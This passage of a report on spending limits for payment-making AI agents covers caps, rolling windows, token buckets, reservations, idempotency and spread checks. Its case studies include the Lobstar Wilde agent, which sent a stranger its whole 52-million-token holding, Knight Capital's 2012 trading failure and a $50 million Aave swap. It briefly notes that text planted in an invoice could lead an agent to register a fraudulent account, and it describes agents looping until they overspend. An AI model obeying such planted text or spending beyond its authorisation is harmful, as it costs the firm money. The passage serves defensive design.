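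Suppose each review costs 15 dollars of staff time. Raising the cap from 3,000 to 6,000 dollars avoids 150 reviews a year, which saves 2,250 dollars. It also lets through wrong payments between those two amounts, which would cost about 4,500 dollars each on average if the firm recovered nothing. The higher cap is therefore cheaper if such mistakes happen less than once every two years.

Raising the cap again, from 6,000 to 12,000 dollars, avoids only 24 reviews and saves 360 dollars a year. A wrong payment in this range would cost about 9,000 dollars, so the change pays off only if such mistakes happen less than once in 25 years. A firm that expects one mistake every five years in each range should choose 6,000.

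This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. If reviewers catch half, the expected loss from raising the cap halves, but 6,000 is still the best of the four limits. The calculation works less well for fraud, because someone who knows the cap can ask for an amount just below it. For fraud, the firm should look at the largest possible loss instead of the average.

To cover the insurance premium, the firm can give the insurer its own limit instead of setting a cap of 30,000 dollars for everyone. One Coinbase example allows up to one ether to any address and up to two to one named address. The firm can also set two limits for all payments. Seashail's default policy approves small transactions automatically, asks the user to confirm larger ones and blocks anything above a maximum. The firm could require confirmation for payments above 6,000 dollars and block those above 50,000,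 since it has never needed to pay more than that.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holding of about 52.4 million crypto tokens instead of a gift worth about 300 dollars. Its developer, OpenAI employee Nik Pash, had given it an account on the social network X and a crypto wallet containing 50,000 dollars.

Strangers had created a token called LOBSTAR, named after the agent, and given the agent 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who begged for money on X. One user asked for 4 SOL (a cryptocurrency), worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought some LOBSTAR and then sent the user everything it held.

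Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, values the tokens at roughly 250,000 dollars at the time of the transfer, while HodlFM, a crypto news site, values them at 441,788. The difference is probably due to timing, since ForkLog, another news site, reports that the tokens were worth about 250,000 dollars when the agent sent them and 440,000 after the price rose. The recipient sold them for only about 40,000 dollars because there weren't enough buyers for so many tokens at the market price.

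The cause is also disputed. An X user called Branch suggested that the agent made a decimal error. In this account, it tried to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but confused the token's smallest unit with whole tokens and sent 1,000 times as many.

Pash, writing as pashpashpash, gives a different explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session had crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded 200 characters, and he had to start a new one. The files describing the agent's personality survived, but the record of its token holdings existed only in the old conversation. Pash told the agent to read its earlier messages, and it picked up the habit of giving to beggars without learning what was in the wallet. It bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked the balance afterwards, found 52 million tokens and assumed it had just bought them all.

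Pash's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why the agent sent its entire balance. Under the decimal theory, that balance would have had to match 1,000 times the intended gift by chance. Pash also had access to the agent's records, although he was describing a failure of his own project.

A cap might have stopped the transfer, depending on where its limits came from. The example limits below apply to gifts, not to the agent's trades.

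| Cap on a gift | If the cause was a decimal error | If the cause was the session reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars, using the actual number of tokens and an independent price | Stops it | Stops it |
| 1,000 dollars, using the agent's own estimate of the value | Allows it, at about 300 dollars | Allows it, at about 300 dollars |
| 100,000 tokens, using the agent's conversion of units | Allows it, reading 52,439 tokens | Stops it, reading 52.4 million |
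| The number of tokens just bought, as the agent remembers it | Stops it | Allows it, because the agent took its whole balance for the purchase |
| The number of tokens just bought, from the record of the trade | Stops it | Stops it |
| 10% of the wallet's LOBSTAR tokens, using the actual balance | Stops it | Stops it |

The limit of 1,000 dollars would have allowed the agent's ordinary gifts and the 500-dollar rewards it later paid people for completing tasks. It would have stopped this transfer at any of the reported values, and even at the 40,000 dollars the recipient received.

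A token only a few days old might not have a price in the policy's data source, though. A dollar cap that blocks any transfer it can't price would then block the ordinary gifts too. The 10% cap needs no price, and decimal places don't affect it as long as the transfer and the balance are in the same unit. But the 10% cap would have allowed a gift of 5.2 million tokens, worth at least 25,000 dollars at the reported prices.

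## Has too much already gone out?

Twenty payments of $5,900 all pass a per-action cap of $6,000 but together move $118,000. To stop them, the policy needs a running total, which is the sum or count of the payments it has already allowed within a stated period.

### What to count

A firm can count payments or add up their value for a single agent, account or counterparty (the person or firm on the other side of the payment), depending on what it wants to check.

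| Limit for each | On the number of payments | On their total value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Is this agent stuck in a loop? | How much can this agent lose before someone steps in? |
| Account | Is money leaving this account unusually often? | Can the account bear another payment? |
| Counterparty | Have we already paid them today? | Have we paid them too much today? |

A limit on the number of payments and a limit on their total value catch different mistakes. If an agent repeats a 2-dollar refund 1,000 times, the 2,000-dollar total stays under a value limit of 10,000 dollars. A limit of ten refunds an hour would stop the loop after 20 dollars. But it would allow ten refunds of 6,000 dollars each, a total of 60,000 dollars, which the value limit would block.

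Limits per counterparty don't protect the account as a whole. A firm with 50 suppliers and a daily limit of 10,000 dollars for each could still send out 500,000 dollars in a day, so it also needs a limit on the account.

The total has to include payments that didn't come from the agent. If a clerk sent this morning's 5,000 dollars to the supplier by hand and the software adds up only the agent's payments, its total for that supplier is zero. Circle, which offers a wallet for agents that pay in digital dollars, describes a similar gap. The agent can approve another party to withdraw money later, and Circle counts the full approved amount when the agent submits the approval. A party with an older approval can still withdraw money outside Circle, where no limit applies.

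### Fixed windows, rolling windows and token buckets

With a fixed window, the software adds up the payments since a set time, usually midnight, and then starts again from zero. A payment of *a* dollars passes if

*S* + *a* ≤ *L*

where *S* is the total so far in the window and *L* is the limit. This is simple to store and explain, but it has a weakness at midnight. Under a limit of 10,000 dollars a day, an agent can send two payments of 5,000 dollars at 23:59 and two more at 00:01. That moves 20,000 dollars in two minutes, and every payment complies with the limit.

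A rolling window covers the most recent 24 hours, so it doesn't reset at midnight. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) defines *S* to include payments made strictly after the window began and no later than the time of the check, so a payment made exactly 24 hours ago no longer counts. In Peng's design, the system that holds the records also supplies the time, because a caller that supplied its own time could move the window.

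Rolling windows can block payments that seem reasonable. If a supplier received 6,000 dollars at 10:00 on Monday and the agent tries to send another 6,000 at 09:50 on Tuesday, the 24-hour total would be 12,000 dollars, which is over the limit, so the payment fails. Ten minutes later it would pass, because Monday's payment would no longer count. The software also has to store the time and amount of every payment in the window instead of a single total.

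A token bucket works like an allowance that builds up over time. The tokens are units of permission, in this case dollars, and have nothing to do with crypto tokens. The bucket holds at most *b* dollars and gains *r* dollars a day until it is full. Each payment takes its amount out of the bucket, and the policy refuses any payment larger than what the bucket holds. Before each check, the software updates the level:

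level = min(*b*, previous level + *r* × time since the last update)

In any period of length *t*, at most *b* + *rt* dollars can go out. The bucket holds no more than *b* at the start of the period, gains no more than *rt* during it, and can't go below zero.

By this formula, an agent could spend 20,000 dollars in a day if someone made the easy mistake of implementing a 10,000-dollar daily limit as a token bucket with *b* set to 10,000 dollars and *r* to 10,000 dollars a day. The agent could spend 10,000 dollars at once and another 10,000 as the bucket refilled. To keep every 24-hour period within the limit, *b* plus one day's refill must not exceed 10,000 dollars. The bucket must also hold at least 6,000 dollars to allow the largest payment that the per-action cap permits, which leaves at most 4,000 dollars a day for the refill.

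| Method | Most that can go out in two minutes | Most in any 24 hours | What the software stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 10,000 dollars per calendar day | 20,000 dollars | 20,000 dollars | One total and the date |
| Rolling window, 10,000 dollars per 24 hours | 10,000 dollars | 10,000 dollars | The time and amount of each payment in the window |
| Token bucket, *b* = 10,000, *r* = 10,000 a day | 10,014 dollars | 20,000 dollars | The level and the time of the last update |
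| Token bucket, *b* = 6,000, *r* = 4,000 a day | 6,006 dollars | 10,000 dollars | The level and the time of the last update |

The smaller bucket refills slowly. It takes 36 hours to refill after a payment of 6,000 dollars, and over a month it allows only about 4,000 dollars a day. A rolling window is better for supplier payments, which are few and large, because the extra storage is trivial. Token buckets suit frequent small payments, such as an agent buying data by the request.

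A daily limit on its own can miss overspending that builds up over many days. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of 47,000 dollars for model usage. They spent an average of about 4,300 dollars a day, so a daily limit of 10,000 dollars would probably never have stopped them. At that rate, a weekly limit of 25,000 dollars would have stopped them on the sixth day.

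Some wallets for agents therefore combine limits over several periods. Cobo offers rolling windows of one hour, 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days. Circle's global limit requires four caps, one each per transaction, day, week and month, and none may exceed the next. If the owner sets no limit, Circle applies a default of 100 digital dollars a month.

### The euro invoice

At the quoted rate, the invoice would raise today's total for the supplier from 5,000 to 10,332.80 dollars, which is 332.80 above the daily limit of 10,000. The policy therefore blocks the agent from sending the payment and refers it to a person who can approve larger sums. At the reference rate, the total would still be over the limit, at 10,280 dollars.

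The result depends on whether the policy includes the new payment in the total. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system for controlling a company's use of language models, with rules that send a warning when a user has spent 90% of an allowance and block further use at 100%. Such a rule would compare the 5,000 dollars already spent with the 10,000 limit and let the invoice payment through. Checking only past spending makes sense for model usage because, as Ye and Tan explain, the cost of a call is known only after it has finished. The amount of an invoice payment is known beforehand, so the policy can add it to the total before checking the limit.

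The choice of window also affects whether the limit allows the invoice. If the firm used the larger token bucket, the bucket would have been full at 09:00, when the 5,000 dollars went out. By 15:00 it would have refilled by 2,500 dollars to 7,500, enough for the invoice.

The total can exceed the limit without anyone having made a mistake, because the morning's 5,000 dollars may have paid for a different delivery. The limit can also miss a duplicate payment, because paying a 2,000-dollar invoice twice comes to only 4,000 dollars. To detect duplicates, the policy needs a separate rule that checks the invoice number and allows a second payment only if the accounts show that part of the invoice is still unpaid.

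Cobo's refusals include the current total, the limit and the time at which the window resets. An agent can use this information to wait until the payment fits, or to tell the supplier when to expect it. It can also split the payment, sending part of the invoice today and the rest tomorrow. Splitting the payment complies with the limit, which controls only how fast the money leaves.

### A total has to be stored somewhere

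Peng calls a policy stateless if it depends only on the request, and stateful if it also depends on records that change as actions take effect. A cap on one payment can be stateless, but a daily limit must be stateful. The rules in the AWS service can't read payment history, so they can enforce the $6,000 cap but not the daily limit.

A common workaround is for the program that runs the policy to look up the total already paid out and attach it to the request. The policy then compares that total with the limit. This works if payments arrive one at a time, but if they overlap, the total can be out of date by the time a payment goes out.

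### Two payments at the same moment

Suppose the supplier has received 5,000 dollars today and two agents each try to send it 4,000 more. If both checks run at the same moment, each reads a total of 5,000 dollars, adds 4,000, gets 9,000 and allows the payment. The supplier ends up with 13,000 dollars, although both calculations were correct at the time. Peng calls this stale authorization.

In one of Peng's experiments, 256 transfers were attempted against a budget that had room for 50. When the software checked the total without coordinating the transfers, about 79 went through on average. When Cedar, the AWS policy language, made the decision from a total supplied with each request, about 81 did. Every method that kept the check and the transfer together allowed exactly 50. A better-written Cedar rule would not have fixed the problem, because the fault lay in how the test connected the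 policy to the records.

To prevent this, the policy reserves the amount when it allows a payment. The reservation counts towards the total straight away, so the software must check the total and add the reservation in one step that no other payment can interrupt. The software then commits the reservation as a permanent entry if the payment succeeds, or releases it if the payment never happens.

| Event | Sent today | Reserved | Outcome |
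|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5,000 | 0 | |
| Agent A requests 4,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | The total would be 9,000, so the policy reserves the amount |
| Agent B requests 4,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | The total would be 13,000, so the policy refuses |
| A's payment succeeds | 9,000 | 0 | The software commits the reservation |
| Or: A's payment never starts | 5,000 | 0 | The software releases the reservation, and B can try again |

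OpenPit's *Policy contracts*, a guide to a library of checks for trading software, describes how a policy can reserve something and then either commit the reservation or roll it back. The policy supplies a function for each outcome along with its decision, and the library calls whichever applies.

A payment is hard to count when its outcome is unknown. If the connection fails after the software sends the request, the money may or may not have left. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, releases the amount reserved for an action only if the action definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it counts the full reserved amount against the limit. This can block a legitimate payment later in the day, but releasing the amount could let the agent exceed the limit.

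Some systems count only finished payments. *APEX* (2026), a system for agents that pay for access to online services, computes daily spending from records of settled and used payments, so requests that never led to a payment don't count toward the total. But unless something else reserves the amount, two payments waiting to settle can both pass a check against the same total, as in the example above.

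Reservations also matter when a payment needs a person's approval. If a manager takes an hour to approve 4,000 dollars, other payments may use up the limit in the meantime. In Peng's tests, which included competing transfers during the wait, every waiting approval became invalid if the software only checked the total again at the end. With reservations, all of them stayed valid. However, a reservation makes other payments to the supplier fail while the manager decides, so it should expire after some time.

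Coordination slows the software down a little. Peng compared a single lock on all transfers with separate locks for each budget. When each transfer needed 10 milliseconds of protected work, the single lock handled about 53 transfers a second and the separate locks about 86. A firm that pays a few hundred invoices a day wouldn't notice the difference, so it can use one lock, as long as the software doesn't hold the lock while waiting for a person.

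In Peng's tests, the budget and the transfers were in one database, which can record both together or neither. A bank's payment system is outside the firm's database, so that guarantee doesn't cover it. Peng proposes reserving the amount before contacting the outside system and settling the reservation once the result is clear, but leaves designing and testing this to future work.

### Retries

When a payment request gets no answer, an agent often sends it again. If the first request went through, the supplier receives the money twice.

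The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique identifier attached to each payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the result of the first instead of paying again. A language model that retries by writing a new tool call may well generate a new key too, and the provider would then treat the retry as a new payment. The surrounding software should therefore create the key, for example from the invoice number and the instalment. The reservation needs the same key, or a retry will reserve the amount a second time and use up the limit without any money leaving.

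*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a payment ledger in which the software records the payee and the maximum amount before it asks the provider to issue a payment instruction. If the software crashes between the two steps, the ledger contains a payment that never happened. With the steps reversed, a crash could leave a real payment out of the ledger, and the total would be too low.

The ledger in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* never removes or lowers an entry. A retry reuses the original identifier, and the provider must keep the total charged for an instruction, including fees, within that instruction's maximum. The money that leaves the account therefore can't exceed the sum of the entries. But a payment with a maximum of $100 uses up $100 of the budget even if the merchant charges only $60.

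Idempotency keys don't help if the agent starts a new payment each time instead of retrying the old one. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overspent. The money went on language model usage, not payments to suppliers, but the same thing can happen with payments. A loop that costs a few cents per attempt can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The cases come from public reports of problems, so they show that such overruns recur in many systems but not how common they are. A limit on the number of payments is the best defence against such a loop, since each attempt is too small to trigger any other check.

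### Several agents with one budget

Firms often run more than one agent, and each may have its own copy of the policy. If three agents each have a daily limit of 10,000 dollars for the same supplier, the supplier can receive 30,000 dollars a day.

FINRA's *Market Access Controls*, guidance from the body that supervises US brokers, describes two effective ways to handle this in trading. A broker can give each account or system a smaller limit, so that the limits add up to a reasonable total, or it can add up usage across all of them before each trade. The three agents would either get about 3,333 dollars each or share a single limit of 10,000 dollars.

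Separate limits need no coordination, so they keep working when the connection between the agents fails. But they waste capacity. With 3,333 dollars each, none of the agents could pay the euro invoice, even on a day when the supplier had received nothing. Ye and Tan reduce the waste by keeping 10 to 15% of the budget in reserve and returning what each agent leaves unspent to a common pool. In 50 trials, the budgets their software assigned never exceeded the total. One agent still used 56,000 tokens (units of text processed by the model) against a budget of 40,000 before the software stopped it, because the number of tokens a call used became known only when the call ended.

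A shared total makes better use of the budget, but it requires the locking described above. Khan tested agents that drew on one budget at the same time. They overspent in all 30 runs without a lock and in none with a properly locked counter. Khan's own software prevents the mistake earlier, because a program that lets two agents hold the same budget won't compile. For a firm that already uses a locked ledger, its main benefit would be protection against a developer who forgets the lock.

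### One counterparty with two account numbers

A limit per counterparty works only if the software recognises the counterparty across different accounts. The simplest design keeps a total for each account number, so a supplier with accounts at two banks can receive 20,000 dollars a day under a daily limit of 10,000. A fraudster can get around the limit by opening more accounts.

It is safer to keep the total paid to each supplier in the firm's own records and to link every known account number to a supplier. The agent must not be able to create these links, since planted text in an invoice could cause it to register a second account as a new supplier. A person should review any payment to an account number that isn't in the records. Companies with the same owner are harder to link, because the firm may not know they are connected. The limit on the whole account remains as a backstop.

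Conversely, a limit per account number can treat many counterparties as one. Many sellers on an online marketplace may receive their money through the marketplace's single account, so the limit would refuse legitimate payments to them.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A missing running total caused a well-documented automated trading failure at Knight Capital, a large US broker. The facts come from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

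Knight used a program called SMARS to send customers' orders to the market. SMARS split a "parent" order, such as a request to buy 1,000 shares, into smaller "child" orders. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought or sold for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

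In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which now had no working counter. It kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system detected that they were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

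In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

A cap on each order would not have stopped the error, because the 4 million trades covered about 397 million shares, or roughly 100 shares each. A cap on the total for each parent order would have stopped it as soon as the first parent order was filled. The SEC suggests a similar control, which compares the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it.

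Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to the software that sent orders. If the positions grew at an even pace and all landed in that account, they would have passed the limit in about a second. Knight relied instead on staff watching a screen that showed positions only after the trades. The screen didn't show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from.

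Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. An automatic stop would have limited the loss without anyone needing to understand the cause.

### The trading rules in the US and the EU

Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), which applies to brokers with direct access to US markets, already required Knight to have such a stop. Knight's staff had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but the review mainly listed existing controls and didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

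The equivalent EU requirements are in Article 15 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. Neither text applies to supplier payments, but most of their controls have a direct equivalent there.

| Purpose | US rule | EU rule | Equivalent for payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit one order | Rejects orders beyond a set size | Maximum value and volume for an order | Per-action cap |
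| Limit the total | Credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker | Controls, where appropriate, on exposure to each client, instrument, trader, desk or the whole firm | Totals for each counterparty, agent and account |
| Limit the pace | Size limits over a short period | Maximum number of messages to the market | Limits over minutes or hours |
| Catch repeats | Rejects orders that appear to be duplicates | Limits how often an algorithm can repeat a strategy | One payment for each invoice, and a limit on repeated actions |

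Both texts also limit prices, the EU one through "price collars" that block orders outside a set range.

The EU text requires a firm to include every order in its calculations as soon as it sends the order, whether or not a trade follows. By the same rule, an unfinished payment would count towards an agent's limit. The SEC criticised Knight for leaving open orders out of the limits for some of its trading groups.

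Both systems have had trouble with separate controls that don't account for the combined total. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a list of problems found at brokers, criticises firms that rely on several stand-alone systems without considering the total. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, published guidance for national supervisors in February because they had applied the rules on algorithmic trading differently. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* interprets the guidance as requiring cumulative checks, so that nobody can avoid a limit by splitting an order. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* adds that hard blocks are mandatory, while soft warnings are only strongly recommended.

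Under Article 15, a firm may let through a legitimate order that a limit has blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances, for that specific trade and temporarily. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it. FINRA found firms that raised limits during the day without approval or without making sure that the old limits were restored. For the euro invoice, the manager should therefore approve this one payment of 5,332.80 dollars. Raising the supplier's limit to 11,000 dollars would also let the payment through today, but the higher limit would stay in place until someone lowered it.

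Article 15 also requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff switches it on again. A daily limit, by contrast, resets by itself. If an agent starts repeatedly paying a false invoice on a Friday, a limit of 10,000 dollars per calendar day lets it send up to 40,000 dollars by Monday evening. Suspending the agent when it first reaches the limit keeps the loss to 10,000 dollars but delays any legitimate payments until someone returns to work.

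## Is the price or exchange rate fair?

An amount cap limits how much the firm sends, but the firm can still lose money to a poor exchange rate. At 1.2500 dollars per euro, an invoice of 4,800 euros would cost exactly 6,000 dollars, which complies with the per-action cap but is 720 dollars more than at the reference rate of 1.1000. If the agent sends a fixed sum in dollars, the overcharge does not show in the amount at all. A payment of 5,280 dollars is the right size for this invoice at the reference rate, but at 1.1110 the supplier receives only 4,752.48 euros.

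### The spread

To catch a bad rate, the policy measures how far the quote is from the reference rate. For a buyer, the spread in basis points is

spread = (*q* − *m*) ÷ *m* × 10,000

where *q* is the quoted price of one unit and *m* is the reference price. For the invoice, (1.1110 − 1.1000) ÷ 1.1000 × 10,000 = 100 basis points, which costs the firm 52.80 dollars. The limit is 50 basis points, so the policy denies the payment and the agent should seek another quote. The highest quote that would pass is 1.1055. Price collars, which the EU trading rules require, do a similar job for orders on an exchange.

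The formula goes wrong if the provider quotes euros per dollar. The same offer is then 0.9001 against a reference of 0.9091, or about −99 basis points, which looks like a bargain. The software should first convert every quote into the price of one unit of the currency the firm is buying. If the firm is selling, a lower price is worse, so the software should reverse the sign.

A quote far below the reference is also suspicious. Providers rarely offer rates that lose them money, so a quote of 1.0500 more likely means that the reference is out of date or that one of the figures is for another currency. The policy should refer such a payment.

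When the agent looks for a better quote, it shouldn't tell the provider the limit, because the provider could then quote 1.1055 every time. A firm that exchanges 5 million dollars a year at a spread of 49 basis points loses about 24,500 dollars without breaking the rule, so it should also review its average spread. If several providers all quote above the limit, the supplier still needs to be paid, so the policy should refer the payment to a person after a few denials.

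### Choosing the reference rate

A "market rate" that the provider displays beside its own quote doesn't count as an independent reference. The reference also has to be recent. Suppose the stored rate is 1.1000 but the euro has since fallen to 1.0890. A quote of 1.0999 is 100 basis points too expensive, yet it passes because it is slightly below the stored rate. If the euro has risen instead, the policy will deny fair quotes. The firm should set a maximum age, perhaps a few minutes for euros and dollars, and treat an older rate as missing.

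Quotes expire too, so the policy should check that the quote will still be valid when the payment goes out and that the payment uses that same quote. If a manager takes an hour to approve the payment, the agent will probably need a new quote, which the policy has to compare with a new reference.

The calculation should include fees, because a provider can offer a perfect rate and charge for it separately. With a rate of 1.1000 and a fee of 60 dollars, the invoice costs 5,340 dollars, or 1.1125 per euro, and the spread is 114 basis points. A fixed fee makes the spread large on small payments. For example, a fee of 15 dollars on a payment of 200 euros adds 682 basis points. The firm could therefore allow either 50 basis points or a few dollars, whichever is larger.

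Thinly traded currencies need wider limits, because providers charge more for the risk of holding a currency they can't resell quickly. A limit of 50 basis points might block every available quote for such a currency. The firm can set each currency's limit using quotes it has collected from several providers.

If there is no usable reference, the policy can't calculate a spread and should refuse. Cosmos documents a swap service for crypto tokens that has one warning for swaps that lose more than 10% of their dollar value and another for swaps whose safety it can't determine. The documentation recommends setting `allow_unsafe` to false.

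A reference price can be independent and recent but still wrong. On 10 March 2026, a misconfigured price source at Aave, a crypto lending service, undervalued a token that borrowers had put up as collateral. Rekt's *Price Impact Kills* (2026), an article on an anonymous crypto site, puts the error at about 2.85%. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports that this was enough for Aave's software to sell off about $26 million of collateral from 34 accounts. The error occurred because a stored ratio did not match its timestamp. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, by one of Aave's risk managers, explains that the ratio could rise by no more than 3% every three days.

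A euro reference that was 2.85% too low would make a fair quote look 293 basis points too expensive. If it were 2.85% too high, the policy would accept quotes up to 336 basis points above the market. The policy would catch either error if it compared two sources and refused when they differed by more than a small margin, unless both sources shared the error.

Someone can also move the reference on purpose. *A game-theoretical analysis of potential AVAX-USD price manipulation attack on AAVE* describes a trader who opened large positions on GMX, a crypto exchange that copied its prices from other exchanges. The trader then moved the price on those other exchanges by more than 2% and profited on GMX, whose liquidity providers lost about half a million dollars. This is a real risk for small tokens, but nobody could move the euro this way to overcharge a firm for one invoice.

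### Slippage and price impact

A quote can be bad from the start, or the price can get worse after the quote. Slippage is the amount by which the executed price is worse than the quoted one, usually because the market moved in between. Price impact is the change in price that the order itself causes. Exchanging currency to pay an invoice of 4,800 euros has no noticeable price impact, but a large purchase of a small token can use up everything on sale at the normal price.

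On many crypto exchanges, software can work out the price impact in advance. As *Systemic fragility in Decentralized Markets* (2022) points out, the structure of these exchanges makes it possible to calculate the impact of each trade precisely. Traders exchange tokens with a pool, a program that holds reserves of two tokens and sets the price from the ratio between them. In the most common design, if the pool holds *x* of the token the trader pays with and *y* of the token they want, a payment of *a* returns

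*y* × *a* ÷ (*x* + *a*)

before fees. The average price is therefore 1 + *a*/*x* times the price before the trade, which makes the spread 10,000 × *a*/*x* basis points. To stay within 50 basis points, the order can't exceed 0.5% of the pool's reserve of the token paid in. An order as large as the reserve pays double the starting price.

A quote for the full order already includes its price impact. A slippage limit starts from that quote, so it can't detect the problem.

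### The Aave swap of 12 March 2026

Two days after the price error, someone used Aave's interface on a phone to exchange about 50.4 million dollars of USDT, a token meant to stay worth one dollar, for AAVE, Aave's own token. They received about 327 AAVE, worth about 36,000 dollars. FinTech Weekly's *DeFi Slippage, Aave Swap Gone Wrong* puts the price at roughly 154,000 dollars per token, compared with a market price of around 114. The spread formula gives a spread of about 13.5 million basis points.

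An amount cap wouldn't have helped, because the user meant to exchange the whole 50.4 million.

Aave's interface used CoW Swap, a service on which trading firms called solvers compete to carry out orders. The winning solver exchanged the USDT for ether, then used the ether to buy AAVE from a pool on the exchange SushiSwap. According to AMBCrypto's *Aave introduces Shield after $50.4mln swap causes 99.9% price impact*, that pool held 17.65 ether and 331.63 AAVE, and the solver put in 17,957.81 ether. The pool formula gives a return of 331.3 AAVE, almost all the AAVE in the pool.

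The first exchange was expensive too. According to Aave's report, as cited in Bankless' *Aave Releases $50M Swap Loss Post Mortem, Announces Changes*, the funds were worth about 50 million dollars at the start, 37 million after the first exchange and 36,000 after the second. The user paid about 2,800 dollars per ether in the first exchange, while the value of the SushiSwap pool implies a market price of about 2,070, although Rekt calls that exchange normally priced. A policy should therefore measure the spread across the whole route, from the money sent to the tokens received.

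The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) reports that the user saw a warning reading "High price impact (99.9%)" and had to tick a box accepting a possible loss of 100%. Aave's founder, Kulechov (2026), stressed that the swap couldn't go ahead without that tick. This was a soft warning, like the pop-up at Citigroup. DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* (2026) suggests that a percentage may convey less than plainly telling the user they will get about $35,000 for $50 million.

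Kulechov described the problem as slippage. Grabina (2026), an engineer at Aave, corrected this the same day, explaining that the loss was in the quote the user had accepted. The order allowed slippage of 1.21%, and the user received a surplus of 0.7%.

Grabina put that quote at under 140 AAVE before fees and slippage, while CoW Swap's report gives about 329. The second figure fits the order better, because subtracting 1.21% from it leaves about 325, and Rekt reports that the user signed for a minimum of 324.94. If it is right, the 0.7% surplus is the margin over this minimum, and the execution was about 0.5% worse than the quote. With either figure, a limit measured against the quote would have allowed the swap.

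| What the policy compares with the 327.24 AAVE received | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The signed minimum, 324.94 AAVE | 0.7% more | Passes |
| The quote in CoW Swap's report, about 329 AAVE | 0.5% less | Passes with a tolerance of 1.21% |
| The quote according to Grabina, under 140 AAVE | More than twice as much | Passes |
| What 50.4 million dollars would buy at 114 dollars each, about 442,000 AAVE | 99.9% less | Fails |

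Sources disagree about who caused the loss. Several reports, including one by BlockEden.xyz (2026), blame a "sandwich attack", in which a trader buys just before a large order and sells just after it has pushed the price up. Rekt says that nobody touched the SushiSwap pool before the user's order and that bots took their profits afterwards. The figures above make Rekt's version more plausible, because a purchase ahead of the order would have left the user with much less than the quote.

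Another objection is that the interface may have misled the user. Flashbots' newsletter, *The MEV Letter*, summarises an article by a writer called Ehsan, who claims that Aave's interface showed a good quote while submitting a much worse order. Aave's account contradicts this. If Ehsan is right, the user never had a fair chance to notice the problem. A policy doesn't rely on the displayed quote, because it checks the minimum in the order itself. According to a filing published by Blockworks, a trade on CoW Swap can't validly give users an outcome outside the conditions they authorised, so a sensible minimum is a real limit. At a market price of 114 dollars and a spread of 50 basis points, the minimum should have been about 440,000 AAVE.

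With that minimum, the order would have failed and the user would have kept the money. No good price was available. CoW Swap's report describes quotes from three solvers, the best of which would have returned AAVE worth 5 to 6 million dollars, a loss of about 90%. The software rejected those quotes because of an old limit of 12 million units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work. But Live Bitcoin News' *CoW Protocol Breaks Down $50M Aave v3 Trade Disaster* (2026) reports that the best route needed about 20 million, more than Ethereum allows in one transaction. Later, a solver with a better route won two auctions but never submitted the trade, and the order went to a worse bid, which the low minimum allowed.

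### What Aave and CoW Swap changed

Both organisations published reports on 14 March. Aave announced Aave Shield, which replaces the warning with a default block on swaps with a price impact above 25%. Users can switch it off in the settings. BlockEden.xyz says Aave Shield was running within four days of the swap.

The threshold is also generous. A buyer who loses 25% of a swap's value has paid a spread of 3,333 basis points. On a $50.4 million swap, that loss is $12.6 million. A firm that places large orders needs to limit losses in dollars as well as in basis points.

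CoW Swap removed the old gas limit. yyctrader reports in *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss* that CoW Swap was still investigating the solver's failures and a possible leak of the order before it ran. Live Bitcoin News says CoW Swap and Aave were discussing mandatory cooling-off periods for very large orders. The monthly summary from CoW DAO (2026), the organisation behind CoW Swap, mentions the report but no new block on bad prices.

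Stricter controls already existed. Rekt reports that LlamaSwap, a free swap tool, blocked the same trade when the founder of the group that makes the tool tried it. Marc Zeller, whose firm had just announced it would stop working for Aave, says Aave's previous interface had a hard limit of about 30%. He was in a dispute with Aave's developers, so his claim needs more support than Rekt provides.

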